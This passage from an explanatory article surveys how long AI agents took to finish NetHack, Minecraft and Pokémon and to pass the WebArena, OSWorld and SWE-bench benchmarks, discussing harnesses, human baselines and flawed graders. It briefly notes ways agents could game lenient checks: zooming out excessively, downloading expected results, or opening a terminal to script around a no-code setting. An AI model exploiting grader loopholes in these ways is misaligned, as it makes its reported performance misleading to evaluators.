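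The team spent nearly 14 of the 27 hours on the dragon. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health. Around the 21st hour, one agent discovered it could stack dirt blocks to climb a pillar and break the crystal by hand. The team destroyed all ten in the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. Much of the delay occurred because no agent had thought of this method earlier, and agents in another run might think of it in the first hour or not at all.

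Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is the first time AI agents have completed Minecraft autonomously without tools that people had written specially for the game or a world chosen in advance. Those qualifications matter because hobbyists had already achieved two dragon kills, which the DeepMind paper acknowledges and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes. One used a known world and Peaceful mode. The other used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made tools for high-level actions. It won on Normal difficulty, which is harder than Easy, in 3 hours and 56 minutes, with one death.

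So a single agent with better tools was about seven times faster than a team of four with only the basic library. It also cost less, about $93, compared with $520 for the four Gemini players even at a temporary half-price rate. The models differ, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. But a forecasting question about when an AI would kill the dragon would have had to count the earlier run if it didn't mention tools.

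Mineflayer itself helps the agents considerably. It tells them where blocks and creatures are, including some that a human player could not see, and it includes a route planner. Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) points out that this is not the same test as playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Video PreTraining had to solve the harder problem of seeing and moving, although its goal came much earlier in the game.

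### How the waiting time depends on the question

The times below run from June 2020 for NetHack and from the 2019 contest for Minecraft.

| Threshold | Help | Reported | Time to solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, one win by any program | Rules written for the game, weaknesses in older versions | 2014 | Before release |
| NetHack, one win by a language model | Self-written harness, source code | September 2026 | 6 years 3 months |
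| NetHack, ten wins in a row with random characters | No reloading | Not yet | Censored |
| Minecraft diamond | Human video, rewards for each step | June 2022 | About 3 years |
| Minecraft diamond | No human examples, rewards for each step | January 2023 | About 3½ years |
| Ender Dragon | 37 ready-made tools | 2026 | About 7 years |
| Ender Dragon | Mineflayer only, four agents | October 2026 | About 7 years |
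| Ender Dragon, from the screen | Keyboard and mouse only | Not yet | Censored |

For Minecraft, moving the goal from the diamond to the dragon added about four years. Removing human examples delayed the diamond by only half a year, and removing the ready-made tools delayed the dragon by at most a few months. These comparisons are loose because different groups worked on each goal and few of them tried every route to it. But the choice of milestone clearly mattered more than either restriction, whereas in NetHack the answer changes by more than a decade depending on whether hand-written programs count.

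Counting from these dates also makes AI systems look faster, because both games were already many years old. Those earlier years are weak evidence about modern methods, since hardly anyone was trying to train a general agent on either game. But guides, videos and source code had accumulated in that time, and both winning models benefited from them. An equally long game without such material could take longer to solve.

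### Why these games took so long

Agents that learned by trial and error struggled because feedback was rare, as it had been in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minecraft, researchers addressed this by rewarding each step towards the diamond. That works when the steps are known and reliably lead to the goal. The NetHack contest shows how it can fail, because the score was a poor guide to winning. Language models partly avoid the problem because the text they were trained on describes the steps.

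Knowing the steps didn't help models survive, and mistakes have very different consequences in the two games. The four Gemini agents died 605 times in Minecraft, about once every 2.7 minutes between them. Any one of those deaths would have ended a game of NetHack, but in Minecraft the player reappeared and the world stayed as it was, so the team kept its buildings, its notes and whatever the others were carrying. When one agent drowned while carrying the items needed to find the stronghold, the team had a record of where it died and recovered them.

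A model playing Minecraft alone can still suffer a setback from which it doesn't recover. In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the model got further than any other that Vals had tested. It stored its most valuable items in a chest, and then an exploding monster destroyed both the chest and the bed where it would reappear after dying. The model spent the next several hours growing potatoes and never made up the loss. Its notes mention green shapes and pink pixels, which suggests that it was playing from images. A month later, Gemini's team could recover from hundreds of deaths partly because it had four players and a library that provided the locations of things in the game.

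An agent in a long game also has to remember what it has tried. Both winning systems wrote notes to files or a shared memory, and both used code for repetitive work. Using programs and batches of actions doesn't change the number of turns, but the model makes far fewer decisions than if it deliberated over every keypress, so it has fewer chances to make a fatal one.

### One win and a win rate

The NetHack win came on the third try, which might suggest a success rate of a third. The data are much weaker than that. If each attempt has the same chance p of winning and the player stops after the first win, then

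- the chance of winning within three attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³
- the chance of needing at least three attempts is (1 − p)²

If p were below about 0.8%, the agent would win within three attempts less than 2.5% of the time, and if p were above about 84%, it would need a third attempt less than 2.5% of the time. Any rate between those is reasonably compatible with the result. The calculation also assumes that each attempt had the same chance of success, but the agent may have improved its harness or its notes between games, which would have given the third attempt a better chance than the first.

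The Minecraft result contains even less information. By the same standard, one success in one reported run is consistent with any success rate above about 2.5%. People are also more likely to publish successful runs than failed ones, so published wins tend to overstate how often such systems succeed.

The claim that AI has won both games once still holds, but this matters for questions about reliability, such as whether a system can meet Küttler and colleagues' threshold of ten NetHack wins in a row. A system that wins a third of its games would manage ten in a row about once in 59,000 tries. To have an even chance of doing so, it would need a win rate of 93%. If the risk of death is constant per turn, as in the earlier calculation, that win rate requires a risk of about 1 in 540,000 per turn, a tenth of the risk that gives an even chance of a single win.

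Ryan and colleagues report the only high success rate so far. In November 2026 they said that their company's search tool could find a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its dungeon and dice rolls. AI agents helped write the strategies that guide the search. But the tool can try many continuations of the same game until one of them wins. A player following the same strategies would win far less often, because a player has only one life, cannot take back a move and cannot know future dice rolls.

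## Pokémon

Pokémon is far more forgiving than NetHack. A player who loses a battle restarts at the last healing centre with the same team, so an agent can recover from almost any mistake if it keeps playing. In Red and Blue, two nearly identical versions from 1996, the player explores towns and caves, catches creatures and trains them to fight. To finish, the player must win eight badges from opponents called gym leaders, cross a cave named Victory Road, and beat five final trainers to enter the Hall of Fame.

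### Why the clock starts in 2025

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking*, published on 24 February 2025, used Pokémon Red to demonstrate a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model had won three badges, whereas Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, had started the project on the side in mid-2024. He told Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. Most tests of language models consist of separate questions, while Pokémon requires thousands of decisions towards one goal. Anthropic streamed the games live, and independent developers soon set up similar streams for OpenAI's and Google's models. According to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence*, the companies later gave those developers some support.

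Counting from February 2025 is more informative than counting from 1996, which would give a time to solution of 29 years, because for nearly all of that time no general-purpose model could have attempted the game. But the later date introduces a bias. Anthropic publicised the test once it had a model that could win three badges, and might not have publicised a model that could not get out of the starting house. When a company announces a test because its model has started to do well, the wait for a solution is likely to be short.

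### The runs

| Date | Model and game | Outcome | Screen, harness and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Three badges in about 35,000 actions | Screenshots, basic memory, commands for pressing buttons and moving around |
| 2 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Finished in 813 hours | Screen contents as text, helpers for routes and boulder puzzles; the developer changed the harness during the run |
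| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer version, Blue | Finished in 406.5 hours | The final version of that harness, with no changes during the run |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | Finished in 6,470 steps | More help than the Claude stream gave |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Unfinished; soon afterwards stuck at 230,000 steps with all eight badges | Screenshots with text labels, notes |
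| About March 2026 | Gemini, Blue | Finished | No map or ready-made helpers; the model could write its own route-finding scripts |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Finished | Screenshots with walkable tiles marked, notes; the developer added tools for zooming and saving images |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Finished | Raw screenshots, no maps or game data |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed | Finished | Vision-only harness |
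| 17–23 September 2026 | Jev, Red | Finished in under a week | No screen, only a list of options; Claude Opus 5, the developer and viewers helped improve the list |

The first completion came 67 days after Anthropic's announcement. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, credits the harness to Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google. He built it live on the stream and changed it whenever Gemini had difficulty. The second run took half as long with the harness unchanged, but it also used a newer version of the model. Zhang had also developed the harness on the same game, so the second run doesn't show how Gemini would have done on a game he had never seen it play.

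Gemini had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, so the harness took the necessary information from the game's memory and supplied it as text. For part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and Gemini played about as well. Its win is therefore evidence of planning and persistence, but very little evidence that it could play from the screen as a person does.

Claude had less help, though it did not play from pictures alone either. qingze notes in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* that Hershey's published starter version also sends the model some game data as text. The streamed version added a knowledge base and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. Hershey later removed this critic, so the harness lost some tools as it gained others.

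*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, edited and posted by Julian Bradshaw in May 2026, reports that Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue about two months earlier with a harness comparable to Claude's. Removing the map and the ready-made helpers had therefore delayed success by more than ten months, longer than the delay in Minecraft. However, few people were attempting the harder version early on.

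Models overcame the next restriction, playing from screenshots alone, only a few months later. FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red with sharper graphics. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 finished it from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished it with a vision-only harness, but gives no playing time or step count.

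These results came soon after a much more pessimistic finding in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, March 2026), which reported on a contest to reach and win the first badge of Emerald, a later Pokémon game. Without a harness, leading models made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues wrote that any progress required a harness with perception, memory and planning. By July, newer models no longer needed the perception part, at least in FireRed.

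The step counts in the table can't be used to rank the models, because one step can contain one button press or many, depending on the harness. GPT-5 is listed at 6,470 steps and Opus 4.5 at 230,000. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* compares GPT-5's count with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue longer sequences of presses than earlier Claude models could. A commenter on Bradshaw's post suspects that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it took fewer steps.

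### How Claude got stuck

Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., an office tower, after 29,000 steps and then spent just over 50,000 inside it. The player needs a key card that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often misidentified this one as a bystander. It checked the same floors for weeks before it picked up the card for no apparent reason. Later it spent 112,000 steps in a mansion, unable to work out which switches opened which barriers, and recorded its mistaken conclusions in its notes as facts.

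Those two buildings account for about 70% of its 230,000 steps. A finishing date estimated from the pace of the first 29,000 steps would have been far too early.

Victory Road, the last cave, was harder. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. Opus 4.5 did not recognise the switches and was still stuck there when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Hershey restarted the game. The new model reached the cave in about 30,000 steps, then spent months there. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities for that to work.

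According to another commenter, Opus 4.6 noticed that the switch looked different from the other tiles but dismissed it as an item or decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next ones, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. Claude models that got confused also tended to use Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. This reset the boulders, so the model had to solve every puzzle again, often without usable notes.

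Hershey gave Opus 4.7 a tool for enlarging part of the screen and another for saving screenshots. The zoom tool was an obvious remedy for the missed switches, but Opus 4.7 could see them without it. Saved screenshots partly made up for lost notes, although Bradshaw doubts that they were decisive. The harness also let the model press the A button several times in one step, so it could escape random battles without filling its limited working memory. Opus 4.7 avoided the problem with Dig by luck. When it found the item that teaches the move, no Pokémon on its team could learn it, and the model later threw the item away.

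Even then, the model was stuck on one puzzle for nearly a day because it didn't keep pushing a boulder left, although both its notes and its screenshots showed a switch on that side. The improved vision probably mattered most, but a single run with several changes at once isn't enough to confirm this.

Gemini's 2025 harness had dealt with the same faults by giving the model much more help. *Gemini 2.5*'s description of the harness, which *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces, lists the parts:

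- Text from the game's memory made up for misread screens.
- Stored summaries preserved what the model had learned.
- Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the play and pointed out hallucinations, which could interrupt a loop before it lasted for days.
- For the boulders, another copy received a description of how they move and worked out the pushes in advance.

Once the history in Gemini's memory grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

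### Jev and its coach

The September 2026 run relied most on this kind of help. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, receives a list of options with some facts about each, picks one, and outputs a confidence level. It can't read a screen or write text. Andrew Boyd, whose own company sells a platform for building AI agents, announced the attempt on 17 September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un'IA con l'aiuto di Claude Opus 5*. Jev entered the Hall of Fame six days later.

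Claude Opus 5 followed the game log and rewrote Jev's options whenever Jev got stuck. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that the list of changes reached 474 entries, most describing a failure and its fix. Jev walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes. To limit such loops, the harness began prompting Jev for a decision every six seconds instead of about once a second. Viewers also sent tips, and the useful ones were added to the options.

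Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, first let Jev choose the buttons itself, and it never left the starting town. Jev is a general-purpose model, but the system that finished the game had been fitted to Pokémon Red through hundreds of corrections. The completed run is better evidence that Claude Opus 5 and a developer can quickly build a system that plays Pokémon than that Jev can play unfamiliar games. A forecasting question that excludes systems written for one game should probably exclude this system.

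### What the models already knew

The training data of every model in the table very probably included walkthroughs of Pokémon. According to Bradshaw's post, the first Gemini run got further than an early Claude because Gemini recalled that the player has to cut down a small tree to leave one city. Later Claude models recalled the order of the main events and roughly where to find important items and exits. Finishing the game therefore shows that a model can carry out a long task whose outline was in its training data. It is much weaker evidence that the model could discover what to do in a game nobody had described.

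But the same guides had been available to earlier models, which got almost nowhere. Claude 3.0 Sonnet failed to leave a house, although it almost certainly had information about how to do so. Karten and colleagues argue that using knowledge of Pokémon to make thousands of sensible decisions is very different from recalling an answer, which is where contaminated training data usually inflates scores. The post also reports little sign that models had memorised solutions to the individual puzzles, where Claude lost most of its time.

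This reply is convincing about the trend. If the available knowledge stayed roughly constant while results improved, most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better vision, note-taking or planning. The knowledge was not exactly constant, since later Claude models remembered the tree too. Companies could also have trained models on Pokémon once it became a popular test, though there is no direct evidence that Anthropic did.

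Knowledge of the game could even hurt a model's play, since a model that half remembers a walkthrough may look for things that aren't there. In the second run, Zhang's harness prompted Gemini to act like a player completely new to the game, which plausibly reduced its hallucinations, according to Google's report.

### Finishing and playing well

Several models can now finish Pokémon, so speed distinguishes them better than whether they finish. *SpeedrunBench*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, counted how many frames each model needed to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue.

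| Player | Frames | Game time at 60 frames a second | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

Much of Opus 5's delay came from two blackouts, in which its whole team lost and the game sent it back. In a second test, models could edit a recording of Opus 5's run and replay it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had failed to reach the badge on its own, made its largest gain by avoiding one of those blackouts.

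Most of the people who wrote the paper work at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation services and benefits when a new test shows that models still have far to go. Frame counts are hard to slant, but the choice of comparison affects how slow a model looks. The record belongs to a specialist who has practised the route, and ordinary players are much slower. In Karten and colleagues' test on Emerald, average players took 82 minutes to get through the first gym and the best speedrunner took 18, a ratio of about 4.6. If the ratio is similar in Blue, Opus 5 was about as fast as an average person.

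Emerald kept running while the model thought, and the best entry that relied on a language model during play took 89 minutes, slightly longer than the average person. The winning team's entry took 40 minutes. The team had a language model write scripts for each part of the route, then trained a small network to imitate them and improved the network through reinforcement learning. As in most of the Atari games, a network trained for the task was faster than a general-purpose model, but it had learned only the opening stretch of one game.

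## Websites and desktop software

Unlike Pokémon or NetHack, everyday software has no built-in ending that shows whether an agent has succeeded. An agent can fix a spreadsheet or post a question on a forum in many ways, and often nothing on the screen confirms that it did the right thing. Researchers therefore test agents on hundreds of short tasks, each with a script that checks the result. The score is the share of tasks the agent passes, and the usual target is the human baseline.

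### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, and a tool for managing a shop's content. Researchers run the sites on their own machines, so the pages stay the same between tests. The 812 tasks include finding when the user last bought shampoo and planning a route between museums.

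The agent sees the current page's address and content, and the open tabs. It can receive the content as a screenshot, raw HTML or an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the page's buttons, links and other elements. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents the accessibility tree, with each element numbered. To press "Add to Cart", an agent only had to give the button's number and didn't have to find the button in an image. It could also type, scroll, switch tabs and go to a new address.

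If a task is a question, the script compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the answer could be worded in many ways, the script uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same thing. If a task requires changing something on the website, the script inspects the site afterwards. For example, one task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The script checks that the latest post is in the New York section and contains the words "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route to that final state. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes them by saying they can't be done.

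Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of the tasks and completed 78.24%. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41%. It completed only 11.70% when its instructions told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, because it then gave up on more than half of the tasks that could be done.

Estimates of human performance on WebArena differ. Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 78%, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, had students attempt 100 of the tasks and measured 88%. *WebATLAS* (2025) cites the lower figure as a sign that many of the tasks cannot be done, but the higher one suggests that much of the shortfall was human error. Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the failures in their own test to misread questions and incomplete work. A forecast that AI will reach human level on WebArena could therefore refer to either 78% or 88%.

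Several later groups tested their agents on WebArena-Lite, a cleaned subset of 165 tasks. WebArena's record is much weaker than OSWorld's. It has a clear first score but no reliable date for passing the human baseline, because scores on the subset aren't directly comparable with scores on the full set.

### One OSWorld task from start to finish

Xie and colleagues extended the idea from websites to a whole computer with OSWorld. It has 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every attempt. The machine runs the Linux system Ubuntu with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP.

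In one task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The test proceeds as follows:

1. A set-up file starts the virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet at 260% zoom.
2. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. In some tests it gets the accessibility tree as well, or instead.
3. The agent writes a line of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys. Here it might click on the zoom bar by giving the coordinates of a point.
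4. The virtual machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. If the cells are still too big, the agent can click again.
5. The agent outputs DONE. On the 30 tasks that are impossible, the correct output is FAIL.
6. A script retrieves the zoom level and passes the agent if it is lower than before.

The last step is too lenient. Epoch AI, a research organisation that examined OSWorld task by task, points out that an agent would pass even if it zoomed out to an unreadable 10%.

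The human testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best agent in April 2024, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree alone, completed 12.24% with a limit of 15 steps per task. The best agent that worked only from screenshots completed 5.8%.

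### Passing the human baseline

On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released a corrected version of the test, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to Epoch AI, the update changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, and the lab has since changed another 10% of the instructions. On its *OSWorld* website, the lab asks developers who use the new version to compare their results with other new results. It verifies a score by running the agent itself or, for institutions it trusts, by accepting their records of the test.

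Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the lab's official list, gives the date and conditions of each verified result. These are the main records up to August 2026.

| Date | System | Score | Step limit | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | GTA1 with o3 | 53.1% | 100 | Code |
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 | Code |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | 100 | Code, ten attempts |
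| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 | Code, ten attempts |
| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 100 | Code |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 100 | None |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | 100 | Code |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 | Code |

Agent S3, from the company Simular, was the first AI system to pass the students' score of 72.36%, 20 months after the benchmark's release. Its lead was 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one task. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and selected one of them, whereas Xie and colleagues describe no such selection for the students. With one attempt per task, Agent S3 averaged 66.0% using Opus 4.5.

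HIPPO Agent, from Lenovo, passed the baseline two months later without multiple attempts, but it could still run code. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was the first general-purpose model to pass in a verified test without a code tool or an accessibility tree, scoring 73.1% on 20 April 2026. Holo3, listed the same day, was trained specifically for computer use. The time to solution is therefore between 20 months and two years, depending on the help allowed. Unverified results could change these dates. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.0%, a result missing from the verified list.

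These scores and the 12.24% of 2024 don't form a single trend, because both the tasks and the step limit changed. The step limit alone has a large effect. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The best verified score under the original limit of 15 steps is only 64.2%, from November 2025. The leading models of 2026 took the test with 100 steps, but they might well pass the baseline with 15.

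The human score of 72% was also measured on the old version. The corrections removed faults that had presumably hindered some of the students, so people would probably score higher on OSWorld-Verified. If the true human score were 85%, the first system to pass it would have been Intelligence-Indeed Agent in July 2026, seven months after Agent S3 passed 72%. The date when AI systems passed the human score is therefore uncertain, but there is much less doubt that they have passed it, since the leading scores are now well above 72%.

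### What a high OSWorld score means

Another problem, according to Epoch AI's examination, is that many of the tasks require little use of the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, where a user types text commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it. A person would do this by hand or with the spreadsheet's own functions, but an agent can write a short script that edits the file.

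Most of the tasks are also small. A typical one takes six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and only about 12% take more than 20. Some requests are harder to understand than to carry out. For example, one task involved aligning "the first textbox" on a slide, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about what that meant.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, while Epoch AI's own calculation gives 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grading script also requires pickup and drop-off to be at noon. About another 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. The script for a TripAdvisor hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a site redesign would make the task impossible to pass.

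These faults can lower scores when a stored answer is wrong, or raise them when a checking script is too lenient. They matter most when the difference between two scores is small, as it was in December 2025. They also limit how much further scores can meaningfully rise. If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, a system that scores 90.2% may already be completing nearly all of the others.

The use of scripts is a more serious objection to the claim that AI has reached human-level computer use. An employer who wants a correct spreadsheet may not care how the agent produced it, but many programs can't be controlled by script, so the agent has to use the screen. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in August 2026, achieved without a code tool, is only a partial answer to this objection, because an agent can still open a terminal with mouse and keyboard. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which also had no code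 tool, install Python packages for editing spreadsheets.

The tasks and their solutions are also public, with no private set to guard against contamination. An agent with internet access could download the expected result during a test, although Epoch AI knows of no case of this. The record supports the claim that several systems now outperform students new to the software on short tasks, partly by writing code.

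### Why the makers started again

By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which suggested that AI had largely solved desktop work. Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab and elsewhere disputed this in *OSWorld 2.0*, published that month, arguing that the benchmark's tasks were short and rarely involved more than one or two programs.

The new test has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the median in the first version. In one example, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, matching receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, and taking personal details from an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another language model.

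The lab also dealt with some of the old faults. It built 31 websites, so the tasks depend far less on live pages, and two people completed each task before release to check that it was possible. Scripts remain useful, however, as about a quarter of the actions Yuan and colleagues analysed were terminal commands.

Checking scripts now look at about 27 points per task on average, which allows two different scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. Partial credit is the average share of the available points, so an agent that misses one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% for that task, but zero under full completion. With up to 500 steps per task, Opus 4.8 came first with 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit. Its average on the tasks it failed to finish must then have been

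(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%.

Opus 4.8 typically did a substantial part of the work but still got something wrong. The partial-credit and task-completion scores are both informative, but an expense claim that is 43% correct is of little use to someone who needs a correct one. Partial credit is also easier to raise. GPT-5.5 came within about five points of Opus 4.8 on partial credit with a sixth of the output, yet it finished only 13.0% of the tasks.

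### The latest comparable score

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6% from June, which counts only finished tasks. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks test results, it also covers only an offline subset of a revised August release, so it isn't comparable with Opus 4.8's 54.8% either.

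The best comparison comes from the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the test with XLANG Lab. Snorkel AI ran Claude Opus 5 with the same step limit and effort setting as the June record, and the model fully completed 31.4% of tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) had reported 21.2% in August for a model with more than a trillion parameters.

| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Tested by |
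|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | Its developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |

Even the 31.4% may not be exactly comparable with the June result, because Snorkel AI doesn't state which release of the tasks it used. Its page also has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit. The gap between the two Opus 5 entries is larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and the lower Opus 5 entry. So full completion has probably risen by at least ten percentage points since June, but how much more is unclear, and every listed full-completion score is still below 50%.

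Other details vary between tests. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulate the user and to judge the parts of the work that a script can't check, which account for about 12% of the score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used a Qwen model for both jobs and let its agent run shell commands directly, which the lab's main tests did not allow. Independent repeats could show how much these differences affect scores, but the June record cost about $72 per task, or nearly $8,000 for a full run.

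A forecast question about OSWorld 2.0 should therefore name the release, the step limit and the type of score. Epoch AI charts full completion on the test, whereas Steel.dev ranks systems by partial credit because partial credit scores separate them better.

### From the first version to the second

On the first version, the best agents that Yuan and colleagues tested scored between 79% and 83%, above the human baseline. On the second, none completed more than 21% of the tasks. The scores on the second version are close to first-contact scores because the tasks were new, although the agents knew the general format and many of the programs. A forecast that assumed agents would do as well on the second version as on the first would have been about 60 percentage points too high.

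The length of the tasks explains only part of the drop. None of the models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, but even on tasks of under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished only 20% to 24%. The agents could generally click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot conditions the user had set, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their results. The first version had rarely tested for these failures.

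The makers also chose the new tasks to be hard for current agents, so the size of the drop reflects how far they raised the difficulty. The skills that the first version measured carried over to the second, but they were no longer enough to complete the tasks.

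## Code repositories and the command line

Software projects usually come with tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A benchmark can reuse these tests, so marking a coding task takes very little work and needs no custom script like those in OSWorld.

### How a bug report becomes an environment

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks based on real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each project keeps its files and their history in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues, and developers respond with proposed changes. The researchers collected about 90,000 of these changes and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail before the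 change and pass after it.

The agent receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for algebra, which an agent could solve like this:

1. The issue reports that the function kernS crashes when its input is "(2*x)/(x-1)". The error message says that the function used the variable "kern" before giving it a value.
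2. The agent searches the repository for the function and runs the example to reproduce the crash.
3. It finds that, for this input, the function skips the step that gives "kern" a value.
4. It edits the function and submits the changed lines, called a patch.
5. The testers apply the patch and run a hidden test, which requires kernS to return 2*x/(x-1). They also rerun older tests to check that the patch broke nothing else.

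The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Hidden tests can catch errors in a patch that looks right. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, a model edited the correct function, but its patch treated a setting as always on, and a test with the setting off failed.

The average repository has 438,000 lines of code and the average fix changes only 33 of them, so finding the right place is a large part of the work. In the 2023 tests, a search program chose files whose words matched the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one attempt. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the issues, or 4.8% when it was given exactly the files that the developers had changed. The models could not search the repository themselves, or act and see the result, so these scores understate what an agent could have done at the time.

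### From 2% to 80%

| Date | Tasks | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full set | Claude 2, without interaction | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Full set | Best agents | 20% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| July 2025 | Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 65% |
| About August 2025 | Verified | Best reported | 74.9% |
| By February 2026 | Verified | Best reported | 80.9% |

The jump within August 2024 came from a change of tasks. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the original problems, three to each problem. They rejected 68.3%, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could fail a correct solution. OpenAI and the original team then released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o had scored 16% on the full set and scored more than twice that on Verified. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks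 of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

The harness mattered even more in the early years. On an easier subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one harness and 28.3% with another. By July 2025, the SWE-bench team's mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line Python harness, reached 65% on Verified. This suggests that newer models depended much less on the harness.

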